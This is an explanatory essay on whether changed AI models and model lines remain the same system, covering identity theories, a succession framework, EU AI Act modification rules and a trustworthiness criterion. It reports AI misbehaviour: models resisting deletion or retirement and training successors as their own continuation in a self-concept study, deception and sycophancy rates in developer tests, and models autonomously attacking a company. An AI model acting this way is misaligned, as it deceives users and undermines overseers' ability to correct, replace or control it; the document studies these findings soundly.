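On September 29, a week after releasing GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI gave Astra a new role by launching "dots," always-on agents that run on Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser. The shift from chatbots to agents had begun with products such as ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in 2025, but dots are an especially clear example of a role changing while the model stays the same.

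The tiers of a line don't always advance together either. In mid-October 2026, the newest model cards on Google DeepMind's list were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.8 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, while Gemini 4 Argon belonged to the next generation. The Gemini line as a whole therefore need not be in one generation at a given time.

### How the five views judge two changes

The table compares a replacement with a restructuring. The replacement is GPT-6 Luna taking over from GPT-5.6 Luna, considered apart from the arrival of Astra. The restructuring is the launch of GPT-5 with its router.

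| View | New model in the Luna tier, 2026 | Models placed behind a router, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict structuralism | Same line | New line, unless the description of the structure is very vague |
| Flexibility margins | Same line | Same line, if OpenAI had set no limit that excluded the change |
| Variable embodiment | Same line on any principle that follows the tiers | Depends on the principle |
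| Decision history | Same line, if the developer's decisions count as the line's | Not ruled out, but OpenAI may have founded a new line |
| Stage theory | Same line for most purposes | Depends on the purpose |

On the strict view, the new Luna changes only which models are assigned to which nodes. GPT-5, by contrast, added a node, the router, and gave the other nodes new relations to it. A defender could say the line has always been a range of general-purpose models from cheap to powerful, but this description is so vague that it also fits Claude and Gemini. The requirement of continuous realization is also a problem. After launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both and later restored it. If Fable's node requires serving customers, the Claude line ended with the suspension, and a different line with the same models began when access was restored.

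On Lasagni's view, whether a model line survives a change depends on the grounds of its structure. A model line has no charter, so these are mainly the developer's plans, naming scheme and contracts with customers. OpenAI can rewrite most of them whenever it likes, so they rule out few changes. Lasagni's view implies that the line survived in 2025, but it would imply the same after nearly any change OpenAI might make.

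Outside standards might limit how much a model line can change and still be the same line, though such a limit isn't very plausible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the first report about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. If that norm were among the grounds of the GPT line, a model that broke it would fall outside the flexibility margins and begin a different line. But Adler was objecting to what OpenAI was doing with its models, and his objection is equally strong whether or not Astra continues the old line. András Baka's complaint against Hungary raised the same problem.

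On Fine's theory, whether GPT-5 continues OpenAI's line of models depends on which principle defines the line. The principle "whatever general-purpose models OpenAI currently offers" includes o3 in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August. The principle "whatever OpenAI currently offers under the name GPT" excludes o3 but includes its successor, GPT-5. A third principle, which includes only models that users choose for themselves, excludes a fast model that a router assigns to them. People could plausibly mean any of the three by "OpenAI's line of models", and no contract or constitution specifies which one applies.

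The decision-history view is hard to apply to a model line, because the line makes no decisions. One could count the developer's decisions instead, as one has to count Congress's decisions for the Supreme Court. But developers also decide to start new products. Google's decisions led from Gemma 1 to Gemma 4, but also to CodeGemma, PaliGemma and ShieldGemma. All of these are connected to the first model by a sequence of permitted decisions, so the sequence can't be used to distinguish models that continue the first from those that start new lines. The same problem arises with IAOA, whose founding was connected by such a sequence to two separate associations.

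Stage theory fits the way developers report progress. OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with o3, and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. In tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052 (lower is better). "GPT-5 used to be more sycophantic" is therefore true if the relevant counterpart is GPT-4o. "It used to deceive people in almost half of these coding tasks" is true if the counterpart is o3, which did so in 47 percent of them, compared with 17 percent for gpt-5-thinking. A software company that pays for each request might care only about price and speed, and so choose different counterparts. GPT-5.6 Sol also fits the theory easily, since a stage may have two later counterparts.

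### What the structure of a succession can settle

*A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) analyzes this kind of branching without adopting any theory of identity. The framework applies to modified AI systems, institutions, legal entities and organisms. It represents a history as a graph whose points are states, such as saved versions of a model, and whose arrows are modifications, such as training runs or copying.

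At each state x there is a set C(x) of features that someone wants to track, for example honesty under pressure. A modification f from x to y links each feature γ in C(x) to its compatible descendants in C(y), and R_f(γ) is the set of those descendants. Along a series of modifications, a feature has one of three statuses:

- Dead, if at some step it has no descendants.
- Preserved, if it has exactly one descendant at every step.
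- Diluted, if it always has at least one and at some step has more than one.

Suppose a developer makes two exact copies of a model. If swapping the copies doesn't change the representation, any rule that uses only the representation must treat them alike. Recognizing just one of them as the original's continuation therefore requires a reason from outside the structure. This is a more precise version of the difficulty with the evenly divided committee.

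Astra and GPT-6 Sol are not interchangeable in this way, because Astra has the top position and Sol has the name. A structural rule can select one of them, but which one depends on whether the rule is based on position or name. Shkrob deliberately proposes no criterion for deciding which rule to use, and separates the question of which descendants are compatible from that of which ones a governing process recognizes. The three statuses also do not classify successors formed from several predecessors, as GPT-5 was, though Shkrob sketches an extension that could represent them.

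### Whether the line or the company is the organization

All these verdicts assume that a model line is enough like a court or a committee for the theories to apply. Successive generations of models bear only a weak resemblance to either. The members of a committee meet, vote together and can hold one another to the rules, but GPT-4o never had that kind of relation to gpt-5-main. The sequence of models in one tier is more like the succession of chief justices since 1789, whom nobody considers a committee.

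A deployed system is a better match, because its parts work together at one time. GPT-5's router sends requests to the other models, and Fable 5 gives way to Opus 4.8. These relations help determine what each occupant is there to do, but so do the relations between an engine and a gearbox. Ritchie's requirement that a structure depend on social factors does not distinguish AI systems from cars. The division into Sol, Terra and Luna depends on what OpenAI thinks customers will pay for, just as a carmaker's range of small, medium and large cars depends on what the carmaker thinks its customers will pay for.

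Names are also less reliable for model lines than for courts. Developers choose them partly to sell products. They can give one model two names, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or use one name for several designs, as with Gemma 4. Google DeepMind's list of Gemini models includes Nano Banana 2.1. So Aristotle's point about the names of cities applies to model lines too.

The most important difference between the Supreme Court and a model line is that the Court acts as a group. Congress sets the number of justices, but the Court decides cases and can get them wrong. A model may act on its own in some sense, but the GPT line as a whole does not decide anything or make promises. Kahn mentions an incident in July 2026 in which several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI itself then imposed stricter controls on training and evaluation. It could not have avoided responsibility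 by retiring those models and starting a line with a new name.

The company is therefore the organization that persists. OpenAI has employees in defined roles, procedures for making decisions, and debts. The five views apply to it directly, and under them a new model line can count as one of its products. A model line has no counterpart to much of what made identity matter for the prize committee, including the promise to the winner and the blame for discrimination.

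The identity of a particular model can still matter when people want to rely on earlier tests. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for gpt-5-thinking-pro, reasoning that it was gpt-5-thinking with a different setting. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. Both companies relied on the network being the same, not on the models belonging to the same line. OpenAI ran new tests on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but skipped one set of biological tests for Luna because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on easier ones. Retraining raises a further difficulty because Andrea Ferrario's *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) counts it as a redesign of the system.

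### Models trained to identify with their family

Members' beliefs can help determine what a human group is, so it may seem natural to ask the models about theirs. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (October 2026), Hao and Ho trained models to give five different answers about what "I" refers to.

| Self-conception | What counts as the same self | When the self ends |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same trained parameters, wherever they run | When no copy of them exists |
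| Instance | Only this running process and its context | When the process ends |
| Family | Anything in the lineage of saved versions, fine-tuned models and successors | When the lineage has no members left |
| Goal | Any system pursuing the same objective | When no system pursues it |
| Preference | Anything with the same preferences | When nothing has them |

Hao and Ho taught each self-conception to five open-weight models, producing 25 variants. Each was trained on 1,200 short exchanges in which a user asks about identity and the model answers according to the definition. They filtered out anything that stated or implied a wish, an intention or a value judgment, so a variant might learn that it is its parameters but not that it should protect them.

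They then asked each variant to approve or reject a plan to end one feature of its deployment. One plan replaced the parameters and deleted the old ones, while another retired the whole model series. Each variant became more likely to reject the plan that would end what it had learned to identify with:

- For the Instance variants, the rejection rate rose by 52 percentage points.
- For Weights it rose by 45 points, and for Family by 27.
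- For Preference it rose by 24 points, and for Goal by only 8.

The Family variants rejected the retirement of their series more often than the untrained models did, but were 17 to 35 points less likely to reject each of the other changes. They also favored keeping the archive of earlier versions, which untrained models almost never ranked among their top three priorities.

When Hao and Ho described an identical deployment running elsewhere, fewer than 1 percent of the untrained models' answers identified it as the model itself, compared with 70 percent for Weights and 39 percent for Family. Many of the Family variants' negative answers described the two deployments as parts of one self, which is roughly how two members might talk about their committee. The Family variants approved of being replaced by an identical deployment 74 percent of the time, but by an unrelated one only 28 percent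 of the time.

In another scenario, the model was building its successor in the same series. In 96 percent of answers, untrained models chose to make the successor an independent individual that followed the human operator. Family variants did so in 43 percent of answers, and in 48 percent they trained the successor as their own continuation. That preference matters for safety because developers increasingly use models to help build later ones.

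Hao and Ho measured choices in hypothetical situations, not actions. They used one random seed and a light form of fine-tuning, so they don't know how well the effects would last through further training. Some baselines also rest on little data. One untrained model, gpt-oss-120b, gave a decision in only 9 of 64 trials about replacing its parameters and usually declined to answer. But in 72 of the 75 comparisons between a variant and its untrained model, what the variant identified with shifted in the predicted direction.

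The study is good evidence that a model's description of itself can affect which changes it resists, but poor evidence about whether those changes end anything. Hao and Ho were able to train the same starting model to say either that deleting its parameters would destroy it or that it would survive as long as its family did. If both variants are talking about the same object, at least one of them was trained to say something false.

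Both variants could be right if training changed what "I" refers to, so that one is talking about a set of parameters and the other about a lineage, just as two people might use "the committee" for different variable embodiments. But whichever of these a model calls "I," the parameters cease to exist when someone deletes the last copy, and the lineage continues if it has other members.

The Weights variants also illustrate how little authority a trained self-description has. Their criterion is that changing the parameters produces a different individual. Hao and Ho had to add to or change the parameters to teach them this criterion, so if it is applied consistently, a Weights variant is not the same individual as the original model.

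A human group differs from a model line in that its members' understanding of what the group is guides how they run it. A developer could give models a similar influence by letting them decide what their successors will be like. For now, the Family definition takes the boundaries of the lineage for granted. It counts "successors of your series" as part of the self but doesn't specify whether GPT-5 succeeded GPT-4o, o3 or both.

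## Rules proposed for deciding whether a changed AI system is the same system

A regulator needs to know whether a safety assessment still covers an AI system after an update, while a developer can leave the boundaries of a model family vague. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, has a rule about this for high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or identifying people at borders, and safety components in products such as medical devices. The rule applies to individual systems, such as a company's hiring tool, and not to lines of models.

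### When the AI Act counts a changed system as new

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment. This demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider must also specify the system's intended purpose. As Andrea Ferrario (2026) explains in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Article 3(23) then defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that meets two conditions:

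- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, and under *Recital 128* of the Act, the changed system "should be considered to be a new AI system." One example of a change that may affect compliance is a new operating system or software architecture. The recital exempts changes to systems that continue learning after release, as long as the provider determined those changes in advance and assessed them at the start. This exemption resembles Lasagni's flexibility margins, but the default is reversed. In Lasagni's account, a group can survive any change its grounds don't rule out. Under the recital, a change that affects compliance makes a new system unless the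 provider planned for it.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies the rule to a retailer's hiring tool. The vendor assessed the tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs, but the retailer starts using it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify, such as retraining the tool on the past year's applications alone, or lowering the score a candidate needs to reach the shortlist alone. If the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, whether that makes a new hiring tool depends partly on whether the vendor anticipated the replacement in the initial assessment.

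Providers therefore have some control over how much their systems can change without becoming new ones. CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice. If two vendors made the same update to the same kind of tool, the vendor that had planned for the update could still have its old tool, while the other would have a new one. That result would be strange for a test of numerical identity, but it makes sense for a test of whether anyone has checked the tool in its present form.

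A change of purpose alone can be enough. In another of CERRE's examples, a company uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool that filters job applicants. The model works exactly as before, but the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because the purpose is different. The result is less clear if personnel staff merely ask the chat system to summarize résumés, since nobody had assessed it for a particular purpose.

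The rule works least well for systems that depend on one another. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterward. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, following a plan that the assessment covered. This is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives scores unlike those its provider tested it with, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. If the two systems form a larger one, as parts do on Fine's theory, the larger system has changed significantly without a substantial modification to either part.

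The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk requirements on providers to December 2, 2027, for the listed sensitive uses and to August 2, 2028, for systems in regulated products. It did not change the definition of substantial modification. In June the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on how to apply that definition.

The July law has a separate test for systems that reach the market before those dates. The high-risk requirements will apply to them only if their design later changes significantly. This grace period extends to new units of the same "type and model," so a vendor could sell copies of a 2027 hiring tool in 2029 without a conformity assessment, but not after redesigning it. The test therefore concerns a design that many copies share, rather than the persistence of any one copy. Systems intended for public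 authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### Further training of a general-purpose model

The Commission uses a different rule for general-purpose models, because they have no single intended purpose to compare with a later one. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the main stage of training on vast amounts of data. If the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, develops the model further, before or after release, the result counts as the same model. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

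Suppose the original provider used 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model. A third of that is 10²⁴.

| Who trains the model further | Operations used | Share of original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company | 6 × 10²³ | 20% | The company does not become the provider |
| Another company | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 40% | The company becomes the provider of the modified model |
| The original provider | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 40% | It is still the same model |

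The last two rows could describe the same training on the same data and produce identical networks, so the rule can't depend only on the network's features. The rule is closer to the decision-history view, with the pre-training run as the founding and the provider's later work as the history. It also implies that a new pre-training run begins a new model, even if the developer keeps the old name.

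The amount of computation is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Hao and Ho needed only 1,200 short exchanges to alter which plans a model would reject. The threshold makes more sense for deciding which companies should have a provider's duties, because it spares small firms that make minor adjustments to someone else's model.

### Function, commitments and performance

Andrea Ferrario proposes a criterion of identity for AI systems in general, and argues that the AI Act already relies on something like it. He starts from an account of artifacts by Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas. On their account, an artifact's identity depends on its function, the principle by which its parts work together, and their normal arrangement. AI systems with the same function rarely have a standard arrangement, so he uses trustworthiness to do the work of the other two. On the criterion in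 *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a system at one time is the same as a system at another if and only if they have the same:

- Function, such as predicting credit risk from financial data.
- Trustworthiness profile, which is the set of commitments the system has to meet. One commitment might be to keep accuracy above 90 percent, and another to keep the rate of false positives at or below 7.5 percent across demographic groups.
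- Trustworthiness level, which measures how well the system is meeting its commitments overall.

Andrea Ferrario applies this to a system that sorts a hospital's emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease breaks out, mainly among older people, and the patients no longer resemble those in the system's training data. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, along with explanations of what would have changed a patient's priority. The hospital's engineers make further changes without the provider's supervision. The system's accuracy is stable and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians think it is substantially different and want a full reassessment.

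The system still sorts patients by priority, so its function is the same, but its profile has changed because it now has new commitments on fairness and explanation. Under the criterion, the old system has ended unless its original commitments already provided for these additions. The result would probably be the same under the Act, because the changes affect the system's compliance and the provider hadn't planned them.

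The criterion and the Act would give different results if the outbreak had made the system less accurate and nobody had updated it. Under the criterion, a large enough drop in the trustworthiness level would end the system. Under the Act, there would be no substantial modification, because nobody had changed the system, although the provider would still have to monitor its performance. The Act's result is more plausible. If the Supreme Court's judgments got worse while its members, seats and powers stayed the same, it would still be the same court.

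A change of modality is harder to judge. Suppose the triage system has used only written records and now also analyzes the sound of patients' coughs. Andrea Ferrario describes functions in the form "predict X using Y", at any level of detail. If the function is to predict priority using written records, adding sound changes the function and makes the system new. If the function is just to predict priority, it hasn't changed, and the answer depends on the profile. The provider would probably add a commitment about sound, such as a level of accuracy in noisy waiting rooms, which would also make the system new. It would remain the same system only if its existing commitments were general enough to cover sound.

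Andrea Ferrario recommends that providers state a system's purpose more precisely and in a form that others can test. That would make the criterion easier to apply consistently, but the problem of grain would remain, because the more detailed the stated purpose is, the fewer changes a system can survive.

### Whether a system can stop existing and return

Because performance varies, the criterion might make a system go out of existence and come back. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* includes a simple example in which accuracy is the only commitment. The level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90 percent, 0.5 if it is at least 70 but below 90, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a system's accuracy varies over a year as follows, and its provider retrains it in September:

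| Month | Accuracy | Trustworthiness level |
|---|---|---|
| January | 94% | 1 |
| April | 91% | 1 |
| July | 88% | 0.5 |
| October | 93% | 1 |

The formal criterion compares the system at only two times. January's system is therefore the same as October's but not July's, which means it had stopped existing by July and come back by October. The object that was the Supreme Court only while it had nine seats had a similar gap between 1863 and 1869.

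Andrea Ferrario's examples point to a different answer. He concludes that a fitness app does not persist when its performance declines and a new model restores it to its original level. He also thinks that taking a watch apart and reassembling it produces a different watch. To match these verdicts, the formula should require the level to stay the same throughout the period, not just at the two times being compared. He comes close to this when he says that the criterion relies on a continuous path between them. With this condition, the table describes three systems, and none of them returns.

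He denies that AI systems would flicker in and out of existence, because a well-designed measure ignores small variations. In the table, for instance, the drop from 94 to 91 percent makes no difference. The 2026 paper suggests combining accuracy, safety and other measures into a few broad plateaus, so that a system can make up for a temporary decline in one by doing well in others.

Plateaus make the problem rarer but give odd results at their edges. In the simple example, a fall from 90.1 to 89.9 percent ends the system, while a fall from 89.9 to 70 percent does not. Improvements can end a system too, because a rise from 0.5 to 1 is also a change of level. A provider that repaired a faulty triage system would be replacing it, and the hospital could never get the old system back in working order. Most people would say that a repaired system, like a reassembled watch, is the one they had before.

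The criterion can also count two systems that exist at once as identical. Andrea Ferrario imagines two parcel-sorting machines in a warehouse that use different deep learning models. If they have the same function, profile and level, they count as identical sorting robots. But they handle different parcels, and someone could switch one off and leave the other running, so they are the same only in kind and are not numerically one machine.

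The criterion is better read as a test of equivalence. A drop in level then means that the hospital can't rely on earlier test results, but the triage system still exists. An equivalence test would also help with comparing systems. The provider in the triage example had sold licenses to twelve institutions, and if one hospital found a fault, regulators would have to decide which of the other systems needed correction. Andrea Ferrario points out that the Act contains no general test for this. The "type and model" test applies only to the grace period.

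Such a test would be easier to use if performance records were comparable. The July 2026 law replaced the planned binding template for monitoring after release with guidance, including a voluntary template, which the Commission is to publish by September 2, 2027.

### Features that die, survive or branch

Each of the twelve hospitals might modify its own copy of the triage system, so that one system has twelve different descendants. Shkrob's framework can represent this kind of history, but it tracks a system's features instead of the system as a whole.

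Suppose a company retrains an assistant and then replaces it with two specialized networks behind a single interface. Three of the assistant's features might have these histories:

| Feature | Descendants after retraining | Descendants after the division | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure | One | Two, one in each network | Diluted |
| Ability to write French verse | One | One, in one of the networks | Preserved |
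| Ability to imitate voices | None | None | Dead |

"Diluted" here means only that the feature has branched. Both networks might be just as honest as the original assistant.

A dead feature cannot return in the same history, because it has left nothing for a later feature to descend from. If the company again trained the networks to imitate voices, the new ability would not descend from the old one. The framework therefore excludes the kind of return that Andrea Ferrario's formula allows.

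### Why structure cannot choose between exact copies

Suppose an assistant has the authority to approve refunds. The company makes two exact copies, L and R, to replace it, and only one of them may have that authority. Let S be a rule for choosing the successor that uses only the structure, meaning the states, the modifications and the links of descent. Shkrob proves that S cannot choose exactly one copy:

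1. Exchanging L and R leaves the structure as it was, because every link to one copy matches a link to the other.
2. S uses nothing except the structure, so it must treat the copies alike: S(L) = S(R).
3. S therefore recognizes both copies, excludes both or leaves both undecided.

Shkrob gives a similar example from algebra. The polynomial x² + 1 has no simpler factors over the real numbers, but over the complex numbers it factors into x − i and x + i. Swapping i and −i preserves all the algebraic relations, so nothing in the structure makes one of them "the" square root of −1.

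The company can choose a copy in several ways. It can add detail to its description, such as the fact that L runs on a faster server. It can adopt a rule from outside the structure, such as giving the authority to the copy named in a deployment record. It can also consider only one copy as a candidate. If the company adds detail, it would still have to explain why a faster server should matter to who approves refunds, even though this method may look the most objective.

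A structural rule can select an unsuitable successor just because that successor differs from the others. For example, a model line might split into two exact copies of the latest model and one small, cheap model. The copies are interchangeable, so a structural rule can't select one without selecting the other. If the rule must recognize exactly one successor, it has to select the small model, even though that model may have the least in common with its predecessor.

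When a real model line splits, its successors usually differ in some way, but whether they count as interchangeable depends on which features the description includes. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are interchangeable if the description includes only their trained network, but not if it includes their safeguards. A developer that calls one branch the true continuation of a line therefore needs to justify the description or rule it uses. Legislatures face the same problem when they divide committees, and they usually settle it by official decision.

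The symmetry result concerns what a given description can settle, so it does not prove that neither copy is the original. The description might leave out something relevant. For example, if L stayed on the original machine while R went to a new one, someone who thinks physical continuity matters could reasonably say that L is the old assistant. Shkrob's argument shows only that this person has to add the machines to the description or rely on a rule from outside it.

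### What the framework leaves out

Shkrob takes the features and their links of descent as given. Experiments can partly settle whether a retrained model's honesty descends from the earlier model's, but someone has to decide how similar the two must be. The framework therefore inherits the problem of grain, because its answer depends on how finely the features are described. Under a broad description, both models might have honesty, while under a detailed one, almost every retraining might count as the death of one feature and the birth of another.

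Some changes are also hard to represent in the framework. If two features merge into one, both count as preserved, even though the difference between them has disappeared. If a safeguard would survive a modification only when two other features are present together, a modeler would have to anticipate this and build the combination into an earlier state. The framework also doesn't specify how many features, or which ones, a system must keep to remain the same system.

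Even a complete graph may be hard to use, which matters for the AI Act's exemption for planned changes. If a provider plans twenty updates in a fixed order and can skip any of them, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories. Shkrob proves that a computer can efficiently check whether a feature branches in any of the histories a graph allows. Checking whether it dies in any of them is NP-complete, even if no history can return to an earlier state, so no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from features that branch, because such a feature dies only if all its branches do. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a particular provider's plan may be much easier to check.
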